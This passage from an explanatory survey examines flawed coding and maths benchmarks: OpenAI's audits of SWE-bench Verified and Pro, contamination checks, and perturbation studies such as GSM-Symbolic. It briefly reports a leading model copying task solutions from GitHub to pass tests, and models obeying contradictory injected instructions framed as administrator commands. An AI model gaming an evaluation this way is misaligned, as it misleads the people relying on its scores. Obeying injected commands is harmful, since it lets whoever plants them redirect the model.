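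OpenAI removed a task if any of the three developers rated it 2 or 3 on either scale or noted another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. The developers found fault with the tests in 61.1% of tasks and with the descriptions in 38.3%. OpenAI then selected 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks, including as many as possible of those that needed over an hour's work and choosing the rest at random.

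The 68.3% figure is a poor estimate of how much of SWE-bench was broken, and OpenAI calls the filter probably overzealous. If the three developers had objected independently, each would have needed to object to 32% of tasks for the three together to remove 68% (1 − 0.68³ ≈ 0.69). People looking at the same fault tend to agree, so the typical developer probably objected to more than 32% of tasks, but still fewer than the 68.3% that the filter removed.

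GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Part of the increase came from an easier mix of tasks. Scores also rose among tasks estimated to take similar amounts of time, which OpenAI took as a sign that it had removed impossible tasks rather than difficult ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because clear descriptions also make tasks easier.

The rating scales help explain why the outside audits still found so many lenient tests in Verified. OpenAI asked the developers to rate whether tests rejected good solutions, but gave them no scale for tests that accepted bad ones. They could report those only in the space for other problems.

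### The 138 problems that o3 did not reliably solve

In the six months to February 2026, the best score on Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older reasoning models, did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

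| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-strict tests | 49 | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests of functions that the description never mentions | 26 | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| All faults | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |

One of the over-strict tests comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user complained that the tool ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. Where the code marked the variable "a" as text, the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

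The developers' fix added a function called get_annotation, and the new test file begins by importing it. The issue never mentions that name. If a model corrects the diagram but calls its function read_type_hint, Python can't find get_annotation, so it stops at the import and runs none of the tests in the file. Both SWE-bench's original filter for such names and the three developers who reviewed the task in 2024 missed the fault.

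The second kind of fault appears in a task from SymPy. The original pull request fixed three problems in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI chose because o3 had trouble with them. The share of faulty tasks in such a sample will be much higher than in the benchmark as a whole. If 59.4% of all 500 tasks were unsolvable, no model could score above 41%, but the best had reached 80.9%. The figure is easy to misread as a share of the whole benchmark, and the summary of Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, a podcast interview with two OpenAI researchers, states that more than 60% of "remaining problems" are unsolvable.

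The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. The total could be higher because OpenAI's engineers did not review the other 362 tasks. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can have tests that reject most correct solutions. Any number of them could have tests that accept wrong solutions, which an audit of failures can't find.

A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible, so "unsolvable" is too strong a word even for these tasks.

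### Models that knew the fix

One of the 31 was a Django task whose tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Information about the change was apparently in the model's training data.

Contamination therefore has an unusually large effect when tests are over-strict. A correct solution fails unless it uses the name the developers chose, and a model is more likely to use that name if its training data included the developers' code. Two equally skilled models could get different scores because one was trained on more of Django's history.

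OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the reference patch and the tests. It had 15 turns to draw out details that the other model could have learned only from training, and it could change its approach between turns. One judge model rated how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in its questions, and people read the examples that OpenAI published.

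All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Claude quoted verbatim a comment beside the changed code. Gemini gave details of one fix when given only the task's ID.

These examples are good evidence of contamination, but OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized, so the effect on scores is unknown. Measuring it would require comparing each model's results on memorized and unmemorized tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI reports evidence that models are more likely to solve problems that appeared in their training data, but it gives examples rather than rates.

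On SWE-bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model reproduced a complete reference patch word for word. OpenAI gave this as one of its reasons for recommending Pro. The result was a reasonable argument about contamination but was irrelevant to whether Pro's tests were fair.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI examined those tests about four and a half months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in three steps:

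1. An automated filter examined each task's instructions and tests, along with models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 tasks.
2. Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and search the project for conventions that would settle an unclear instruction. A researcher reviewed their summaries and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731.
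3. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's figure of about 30% lies between the two results. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one clear case where the instructions specified a single space but the hidden test required two.

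For the kinds of fault that the agents identified, the engineers' judgments about what was wrong with a task overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. On whether tasks were broken at all, OpenAI reports only that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, so the agents seem to have raised few false alarms. The largest difference was over lenient tests, which were the main complaint for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks) according to the engineers, but only 4.1% (30 tasks) according to the agents.

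Neither count includes faults that the filter missed, because the other 445 tasks did not get the deeper review. If one in ten of those were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 249 to about 294, or 40% of the benchmark.

A later repair of the benchmark suggests that such omissions are common. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team from Reflection AI and Scale AI, the company that built SWE-bench Pro, reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 (66%). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the reviews.

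That percentage is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 30% because it includes 228 tasks repaired for problems in the grading set-up or the software environment, and some of these repairs may never have affected a score. Excluding that category and the miscellaneous one leaves 212 tasks with faulty instructions or tests, which is 29% of the benchmark and close to OpenAI's estimate.

But the team's experience shows the risk of reviewing only flagged tasks. Their last two audits flagged 200 tasks, and after a final pass through the whole set, the team edited 323 others. Most of the edits were to grading files, but at least 77 added a requirement that the tests had enforced but the instructions had left out.

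### A score of 80% on a test with 30% broken tasks

The best score on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Deng and colleagues recorded the first score with GPT-5, and a table in R&D World (2026) lists the second for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, 482 are sound, so Mythos 5 must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If the agents' lower count of 200 is right, it must have passed at least 56.

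Lenient tests could explain up to 69 of the 105. At least 36 would then be tasks with overly strict tests or with incomplete or misleading instructions. A model can pass these by guessing the missing detail, working it out from nearby code or knowing the original fix. A task is therefore "broken" if its result is poor evidence of ability, even if a model can pass it.

Dan and colleagues found that an unnamed leading model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked access to the site, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. Losing the other 114 passes would lower a score on the public set by almost 16 points.

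Even so, much of the improvement was probably real. The best system scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks of the repaired version, with no internet access. Clearer instructions and the removal of 89 tasks made that version easier, and models may still remember the original fixes. But a model no better than the best of 2025 would probably score far lower.

### What the panels and repeated runs added

Outside auditors had already found many of these faults. In June 2025, eight months before OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, the research group Epoch AI published *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). Brand and Denain identified 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions on the public leaderboard had solved, read 40 of them, and judged 14 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty. Jonathan Gabor audited SWE-bench Pro more than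 four months before OpenAI did.

OpenAI found faults in 16% of Verified, while Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10%. Among the tasks its engineers read, OpenAI found faults in 59%, compared with the 35% of their sample that Brand and Denain judged invalid. Sampling error alone would allow a range of roughly 24% to 46% for the 85 tasks, which is still below OpenAI's rate. OpenAI's list was longer and included easier tasks, which would normally lower the rate, so the difference probably came from the reviewing. Six engineers are more likely than two readers to notice an unstated requirement. Olivia Watkins of OpenAI also told Latent Space that faults are much easier to find when reviewers can see a capable agent's best attempt.

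The repeated runs mainly helped OpenAI choose which tasks to review. If o3 guesses a required function name 95% of the time, a single run will usually pass and hide the fault, but the chance of 64 passes in a row is 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%. Running all 500 tasks 64 times takes 32,000 attempts, which is too expensive for most outside groups. Brand and Denain got a shorter list of tasks to review for free, from results that other teams had published.

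*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) showed that over-strict tests could be found by reading. The two Purdue University researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, without access to the project's code or the reference patch. Each model judged whether every correct fix by a competent developer who had not seen the tests would pass. The researchers flagged the tasks for which both models answered no: 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 Pro tasks (35%). The audit cost $94, or about seven cents a task, including the tasks used to check the method.

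The two models together flagged 89% of the tasks already known to be over-strict and 4% of those known to be sound. These were clear cases, however, and none of the sound tasks came from Pro, so the false-alarm rate on Pro is unknown.

Aggarwal and Hu also tested their verdicts by having Claude loosen the disputed requirements in Verified. They then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the fix itself, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, and when they did the same for tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% passed. The higher rate on flagged tasks supports the verdicts, though a patch that passes a looser test can still be wrong.

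In one flagged task, the issue named the standard folder where pylint should store its data, but the test required a different one. All 30 leading submissions failed the original test but passed once it accepted other reasonable locations.

| Audit | Tasks examined | Resources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2024 | 1,699 from the original set | 93 developers, three per task | 68.3% removed |
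| Brand and Denain, June 2025 | 40 from Verified | Reading, with published agent results | 14 invalid |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 from Verified | 64 runs of o3, at least six engineers per task | 82 faulty |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 from Pro, 286 in depth | Agents, and five engineers per flagged task | 200 or 249 broken |
| Aggarwal and Hu, November 2026 | All of Verified and public Pro | Two models, $94 | 117 and 258 flagged |

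Aggarwal and Hu's cheap audit also depended on OpenAI's expensive one. They took 112 of their known over-strict tasks from the ratings OpenAI published in 2024, and used the same ratings to choose their sound tasks. Without those ratings, they could still have flagged tasks for a few cents each, but they would have known much less about how often the flags were right.

The contamination findings required a different kind of access. Anyone can pay to question a commercial model, although 15 turns with each of three models on 500 tasks comes to 22,500 exchanges. But OpenAI's researchers discovered the edit_only case by reading GPT-5.2's reasoning, which was easier for OpenAI to do than for anyone else.

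The kind of fault auditors found depended more on which results they examined than on their budget. SWE-Bench+, from York University, and the studies that followed it examined passing patches and found lenient tests. OpenAI's February audit examined failures and found tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI did not report both kinds of fault until July.

### OpenAI's stake in the results

As a competitor, OpenAI had something to gain from the July findings. It retracted its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro in a post dated 8 July 2026, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. Sol scored 64.6% on Pro, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 80%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suggested that this gap may explain the timing.

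He may be right, since a company has more reason to examine a test on which it is behind. But the host of the Latent Space interview pointed out that OpenAI was already behind on Pro when it recommended the benchmark in February. OpenAI also published evidence that its own model had memorised answers, criticised a benchmark it had made, and publicly withdrew its own advice.

Scale AI's own review also supports the July findings. The company had every reason to defend its benchmark, but its staff found faulty instructions or tests in a similar share of tasks. On their repaired version, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 95.5% and a newer Fable model 99.1%, so OpenAI's model still trails, but by 3.6 points instead of 15. The faulty tasks may not account for all of that change, because gaps between models always shrink near the top of a scale.

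A more serious weakness is that outsiders can't check most of the 2026 verdicts. OpenAI released all its ratings in 2024, but it did not publish labels for individual tasks in either of the later audits, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. With a list of the 82 faulty tasks in Verified and the 249 in Pro, other researchers could dispute particular judgments. They could also calculate each company's scores without those tasks to see whether OpenAI's choices favoured its own models.

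## Altering the questions in mathematics benchmarks

OpenAI looked for memorised coding solutions by questioning models at length. A cheaper method in mathematics is to change the questions and check whether the score falls, which researchers call a perturbation study. A model that works out the answer to a word problem should still get it right if the name Sophia is changed to Claire, if 60 onions become 80, or if the problem adds that some of the onions are red. A model that has memorised the answer should do worse once the numbers change.

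A lower score can have several causes, though, and not all of them mean that the model can't reason.

| Cause | Why the score falls | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The model had seen the original questions but not the new ones | See whether models that can reproduce the originals drop more |
| Harder arithmetic | The new numbers are larger or more awkward | Give the model a calculator, or keep the numbers the same size |
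| Ambiguous wording | The change makes a second answer reasonable | Have people judge the altered questions |
| Chance | The model was lucky on the originals or unlucky on the new questions | Use more questions, and compare them pair by pair |

The two best-known studies of this kind date from 2024 and tested models that are now obsolete. They still matter because a detailed recheck of one of them by other researchers shows how hard it is to separate these causes.

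### New problems to match GSM8K

One approach is to write a new test as hard as the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about 1,200 new word problems without using language models, and matched these to GSM8K on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people could solve them. They kept the new test, GSM1k, private so that no model could train on it.

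The largest drop in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k was 13 percentage points in the first version of the paper and 8 in a later one. The first version highlighted the Phi and Mistral families, whose models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little sign of a drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word tended to have larger drops, which suggests contamination, although the correlation was moderate.

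This design depends on the new problems matching the old ones in difficulty. If they were slightly harder, a model's score could drop even if it hadn't memorised anything. The strongest models scored very high on both tests, which is some reassurance, since harder problems should have lowered their scores too. But with scores that high, a small difference in difficulty might not have shown.

### Apple's hundred templates

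In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) avoided the matching problem by rewriting GSM8K's own questions. The team, nearly all at Apple, chose 100 questions at random from the test set and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 questions each, then ran 25 models on all of them.

*LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) reprints one of the templates, which is about someone who peels food and then sautés it in batches.

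| Blank | Allowed values |
|---|---|
| Name | Sophia, Claire, Sarah and others |
| Food | Shrimps, onions, clams and others |
| Pieces peeled per minute (a) | 4 to 15 |
| Pieces sautéed per batch (b) | 20, 25, 30 and so on up to 50 |
| Minutes per batch (t) | 5 to 20 |
| Total pieces (n) | 60, 70, 80 and so on up to 200 |

Both a and b must divide n exactly, so that every answer is a whole number. The answer is always

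minutes needed = n/a + (n/b) × t

In one version of a question, Sophia has 60 onions to cook. She peels 6 a minute, then sautés them in batches of 20 that take 5 minutes each. Peeling takes 10 minutes and the three batches take 15, so she needs 25 minutes. In another version, Claire has 200 shrimps, peels 8 a minute and sautés them in batches of 25 that take 17 minutes each, so she needs 25 + 8 × 17 = 161 minutes. The reasoning is the same, but the second version requires harder multiplication. The template for this question has 2,096 valid combinations of numbers, and Apple's test used at most 50 of them.

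Mirzadeh and colleagues used a program to check that each template produced the original answer when given the original numbers. They also read ten versions of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the original 100 questions than on the new versions. Changing only the names made little difference on average, changing only the numbers lowered scores more, and changing both lowered them most. The researchers suggested that models were imitating solutions from their training data instead of reasoning.

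They also made the questions longer. One question is how much a 60-minute call costs at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that. The answer is $31. Adding a clause that lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes changes the answer to $24. Also adding a 25% discount on bills above $10 changes it to $18. In the last variant, the added clause contains a detail that should not affect the answer.

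| Model | Original 100 | New versions | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and comes from Phi-3-mini's results. The model scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K and 18.0% on questions with an irrelevant clause added.

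Companies ran both studies, but a university group could have afforded to run either one. Writing 1,200 school problems or 100 templates takes weeks of ordinary work, and the models only have to produce short answers. Apple trains its own language models, but none of them was among the 25 it tested.

### How much of the drop was chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues thought it significant that a model's score varied widely across its 50 tests. Gemma2-9B, a small Google model, had best and worst scores more than 12 points apart. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, that chance alone would produce at least this much variation. They did the statistics on a laptop and also ran a small experiment on one rented graphics processor.

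On a test of 100 questions, a model that is right 95% of the time has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05/100), or 2.2 percentage points. The standard error for Gemma2-9B, which averaged 79%, is 4.1 points. Across 50 such tests, its best and worst scores should differ by about 4.5 standard errors, or 18 points, by chance alone, so a gap of 12 or 13 points is not surprising.

The true variation is smaller than the formula implies because some templates are harder than others, and each test contains exactly one version of every template. Let p_t be the chance that a model solves a random version of template t, and let p be the average of these chances over the 100 templates. If the model's results on different templates are independent, the variance of the number of correct answers is

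Σ p_t(1 − p_t) = 100 × p(1 − p) − Σ (p_t − p)²

The first term on the right is the usual binomial variance. The second is a sum of squares, so subtracting it cannot increase the total. The binomial figure is therefore an upper bound, reached only when all the templates are equally hard for the model. For example, a model might always solve 90 of the 100 templates and solve the other ten half the time. It would average 95% with a standard error of √(10 × 0.25), or 1.6 points, instead of 2.2. If it always solved 95 templates and never solved the other five, its score would not vary at all.

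The measured standard deviations fit this account. Gemma2-9B's was 3.0 points, below the limit of 4.1, and GPT-4o's was 1.9, below its limit of 2.2. The same formula explains why scores varied more on the questions with added clauses. Binomial variance is greatest at 50%, so it rises as a model's accuracy falls from 80% towards 50%. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the increase as a sign that pattern-matching was becoming harder.

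The drop in scores is harder to dismiss, though Apple's significance test did not allow for luck on the 100 original questions. Those questions are just one version of each template, and a model may have happened to do well on them. Apple treated each model's score on them as exact and checked whether its average on the 50 new tests differed. For Gemma2-9B, that average has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so a difference of one question out of 100 would count as significant.

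Ivanova and colleagues treated each model's scores on the old and new questions as samples, and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, while one did significantly better. Their test is too strict because it ignores that the old and new questions share templates. It also relied on Apple's published table, which probably contains copying errors. The table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version the same average and standard deviation on the new questions, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share the same average and standard deviation. Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b account for two of the four significant results in the reanalysis.

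*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) avoided both problems by rerunning 20 of the open models and giving each template its own difficulty in the analysis. Eight models, not including Gemma-7b, showed a statistically significant change. Twenty tests at the 5% level would likely produce about one false positive, so the effect is probably real for several small models. The results for the other 12 are inconclusive, because a test with only 100 original questions could easily miss a drop of four or five points.

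Apple's researchers replied in a later version of their paper. They accepted that their results would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that if only the names change, a model that truly understood a question should either always solve it or never solve it, so any variation is a sign of weakness. Gemma2-9B sometimes solved an original question and failed the same one with new names. Harder arithmetic can't explain these failures, because the numbers had not changed. The failures show that the model was inconsistent, but people also make slips on problems they understand, so inconsistency alone doesn't show an absence of reasoning.

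A small budget can make the problem of chance worse. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations*, an MIT study by Chatziveroglou, Yun and Kelleher (2025), tested 13 models on GSM8K questions with various additions. The budget allowed only 56 questions per experiment, and each experiment used a newly drawn set. At 90% accuracy, the difference between a model's scores on two such sets has a standard error of 5.7 points. Many of the reported drops are smaller than this, including several of 1.8 points, which is one question. Reusing the same 56 questions would have removed much of the noise at no extra cost. The largest drops are too big to be explained by this noise. Filling up to 90% of the input space with unrelated Wikipedia pages, news articles and financial documents lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 62.5 points and that of the reasoning model o1-preview by 3.6.

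### Larger numbers

Apple's researchers tried to keep the new numbers close to the originals, but needed wider ranges to get enough versions of each question. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the example template printed in Apple's paper could not produce the original question, which has 62 toys, 14 of them bouncy balls. The template allows 100 to 500 toys and 85 to 200 bouncy balls.

To see how much this might matter, they tested two models on plain addition and used the results to predict how often each would get all three sums in this problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with Apple's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. These predictions cover a single template, so they show only that larger numbers could explain some of the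 drops.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had evidence that arithmetic errors explain only part of the drop in scores. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a typical solution has four equations, the chance of an error-free solution falls from 95.7% to 93.4%, which would account for about two points of the model's eight-point drop. Arithmetic errors explain even less of the drop on questions with two added clauses, where the model's score fell by half although 97.1% of its equations were still correct. Those questions take more steps and are harder, so a lower score on them is not evidence of memorisation.

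Długosz and colleagues measured the effect of number size across all the templates. For each question they added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the text, which gives a rough count of digits. Sophia's onion problem scores 4.6 by this measure and Claire's shrimp problem 5.8. They then fitted the model

log(P/(1 − P)) = c + v × (new version) + s × (number size) + d_t

where P is the chance of a correct answer, "new version" is 1 for Apple's versions and 0 for the originals, and d_t is the difficulty of template t. If v is still negative once s is in the equation, larger numbers do not explain the whole drop.

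The numbers in Apple's versions were larger. After allowing for this, the drop was no longer statistically significant for four of the eight affected models. Adding number size to the equation also makes the estimate of the drop less precise, so the loss of significance does not show that the drop was zero for those four models.

The researchers also varied the eight worked examples that came before each question. In two of the formats, the model wrote a short Python program and the computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2's drop persisted when they reworded the examples but disappeared when it could use Python, so the cause was probably arithmetic errors. For two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers could find no explanation for the drop except patterns learned in training. All 20 models were open, had under 30 billion parameters and were old by 2026.

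### Irrelevant details

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse on the test with irrelevant clauses, a drop that chance and arithmetic can't explain. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

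Mirzadeh and colleagues then preceded each test question with eight solved versions of the same question that lacked the irrelevant clause. Several models did no better, and the researchers took this as a sign of a deep flaw in the models' reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that the result could be evidence against pattern-matching, since a model that copied patterns should have been able to copy one it had just seen eight times.

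Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been reasonable. People rarely mention a detail in a mathematics problem for no reason, so a reader might suppose that the small kiwis don't count. In another of Apple's examples, the question is how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The models left out the donated items, which seems a natural reading of "if". But the error in a third example is hard to excuse. Liam buys school supplies at stated prices, and the problem is to find what he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year. The answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

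*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how much ambiguity matters. Apple never released its questions with irrelevant clauses, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 1,000 of the ordinary questions. On the 945 usable results, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 all scored much lower with the clauses than without them, by about as much as Apple had reported. GPT-5.5 then labeled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or relevant. On the 117 questions with truly irrelevant clauses, each model's score dropped by between zero and two points, and none of these drops was distinguishable from zero.

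The choice of clauses made the difference rather than the age of the model, since GPT-4o was also in Apple's study and its drop disappeared too. This counts against the post's conclusion that Apple's findings no longer describe leading models.

The experiment's weak point is that a language model decided which clauses were ambiguous, and it may have discarded exactly those that mislead language models. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the labelling instead, it kept 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, and the two models agreed poorly (a kappa of 0.32), although the drop disappeared either way. Some of the discarded clauses look harmless. One stated that the same bags held 8 kg each last season, which a careful reader would ignore for the same reason that Liam's prices last year don't matter. The post therefore shows that models can ignore plainly irrelevant details, but not that the other 88% of clauses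 would have misled a person. Having people answer those questions would settle the matter.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, involved people more in choosing the clauses. For each template, Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three clauses, and a person chose one that was plausible enough to distract but did not change the answer. Qu and Gomes also wrote control clauses, some with the same numbers in a harmless description and others with no digits.

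| Addition to the question | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 85.9% |
| Harmless clause without digits | 94.1% | 85.6% |
| Harmless clause with the same numbers | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Distracting clause | 78.0% | 55.6% |

Extra length therefore barely lowered scores. An extra number in the text lowered Llama's score by about five points, and the clause's apparent meaning accounted for the remaining twelve.

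Qu and Gomes then looked for where the error arises in Llama, which processes text in 80 successive layers. At a given layer, they replaced the internal state for a distracting question with the state for its harmless twin, which the model had answered correctly. This restored the right answer up to layer 22 but had almost no effect by layer 36. Other experiments suggested that between these layers the model selects which operations to perform, before it fills in the numbers and calculates. Attention heads are components that move information between words. Doubling the output of 134 heads in these layers corrected 51% of the failures, compared with 19% for a similar number of heads elsewhere.

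This is good evidence that the models make the wrong plan, rather than misreading the question or making arithmetic mistakes. It doesn't show whether the plan was unreasonable. A model that subtracts the small kiwis would go wrong at the planning stage whether it misunderstood the question or took the clause as a hint.

### Problems that need a different method

In all of these tests, except for the questions with added steps, the method that solves the original question also solves the new one. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang, Guo and colleagues examined changes that require a different method. They edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, in two ways. Each problem received a simple edit that left the original method usable and a hard edit that changed the wording about as little but made a different method necessary.

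For example, the two positive numbers that add up to 12 and have the largest product are 6 and 6, which give 36. If the task is instead to maximise the square of the first number times the second, 6 and 6 give only 216, while 8 and 4 give 256. A model that recognised the original problem and reused its equal split would get the second version wrong.

Scores on the problems with hard edits fell by 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Some drop is expected, because a problem that needs a new method may be harder. The written solutions are more telling, because the researchers found models applying the original method without checking that it still worked. Both models are now well out of date.

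### What newer models have overcome

The stronger models of 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, already scored well on questions with new names and numbers. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) altered the 100 questions behind Apple's templates in seven ways, at up to five levels of severity. Language models wrote and checked the 4,473 altered questions. Golsefid counted a model as collapsing when its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original questions.

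OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, did not collapse under rewording, spelling mistakes, odd formatting, padding or irrelevant sentences, even at the most severe level. The older GPT-4o-mini collapsed at the mildest level of irrelevant sentences. Here too, a language model had confirmed that the added sentences were irrelevant, so the result provides little evidence about how the models handle details that merely seem relevant.

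All four models in the study, including the small Phi-4-mini, did badly on two other kinds of question. Some questions were followed by a contradictory instruction, such as an order to ignore part of the problem. The two stronger models resisted these instructions unless they were presented as commands from an administrator. Other questions had an impossible premise, which the model should have pointed out. The three commercial models did so only 7% or 8% of the time and otherwise calculated an answer, while Phi-4-mini pointed out the problem 47% of the time.

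The prompt may have contributed to this, because it told the models to give a final number. But with the same prompt, the models objected more than 90% of the time when a question left out necessary information. GPT-4o-mini graded all of these responses, including its own, and nobody checked its grades against human ones. The failures on impossible premises also distort the study's overall figures. At the most severe level, o4-mini's accuracy appears to fall from 98% to 65%, but the 65% is an average over both ordinary questions and ones that have no answer.

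Random sampling can also make a model look more reliable than it is. The peeling template has over 2,000 versions, and a model that solves 50 of them may fail on others. Mondorf and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, therefore searched for the versions that are hardest for a model. Their method compares the model's internal state on a new version with its state on versions it has already solved, on the theory that the model is more likely to fail when its state is unusual. The method then changes one blank at a time, keeps the 16 most unusual versions, and repeats this 15 times.

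| Model | Drop from GSM8K, random versions | Drop from GSM8K, searched versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7% | 17.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 9.0% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the versions that the search kept fell to zero within six rounds on the typical template. The larger Llama-3.1-70B held up best of the seven models, with a drop of only 2.3% on searched versions. (Meta makes the Llama models.)

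The searched score does not estimate how a model would do on ordinary questions, because the search looks for failures. It also does not show why the model failed. All the versions of a template share the same logic, but the search can pick the most awkward numbers, and many of the milder failures were small arithmetic errors. Repeating the search while letting the model use a calculator would show how many failures were errors of reasoning.

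The method needs access to a model's internal states, so outsiders can use it only on open models, and the ones in this study date from 2024. Qu and Gomes faced the same restriction. Of all these studies, only *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested a leading model from 2026, Claude Opus 4.6. Its results suggest that plainly irrelevant details no longer cause problems for such models, but none of the studies gave one an impossible premise or searched for the versions of questions it most often gets wrong.

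## Systematic reviews of what benchmarks measure

Perturbation studies test one benchmark at a time. Other researchers have examined dozens or hundreds of benchmarks together, either by reading the papers that introduced them or by comparing already published scores. Both approaches need little computing and take their vocabulary from psychology, where test designers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality.

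### Kinds of validity

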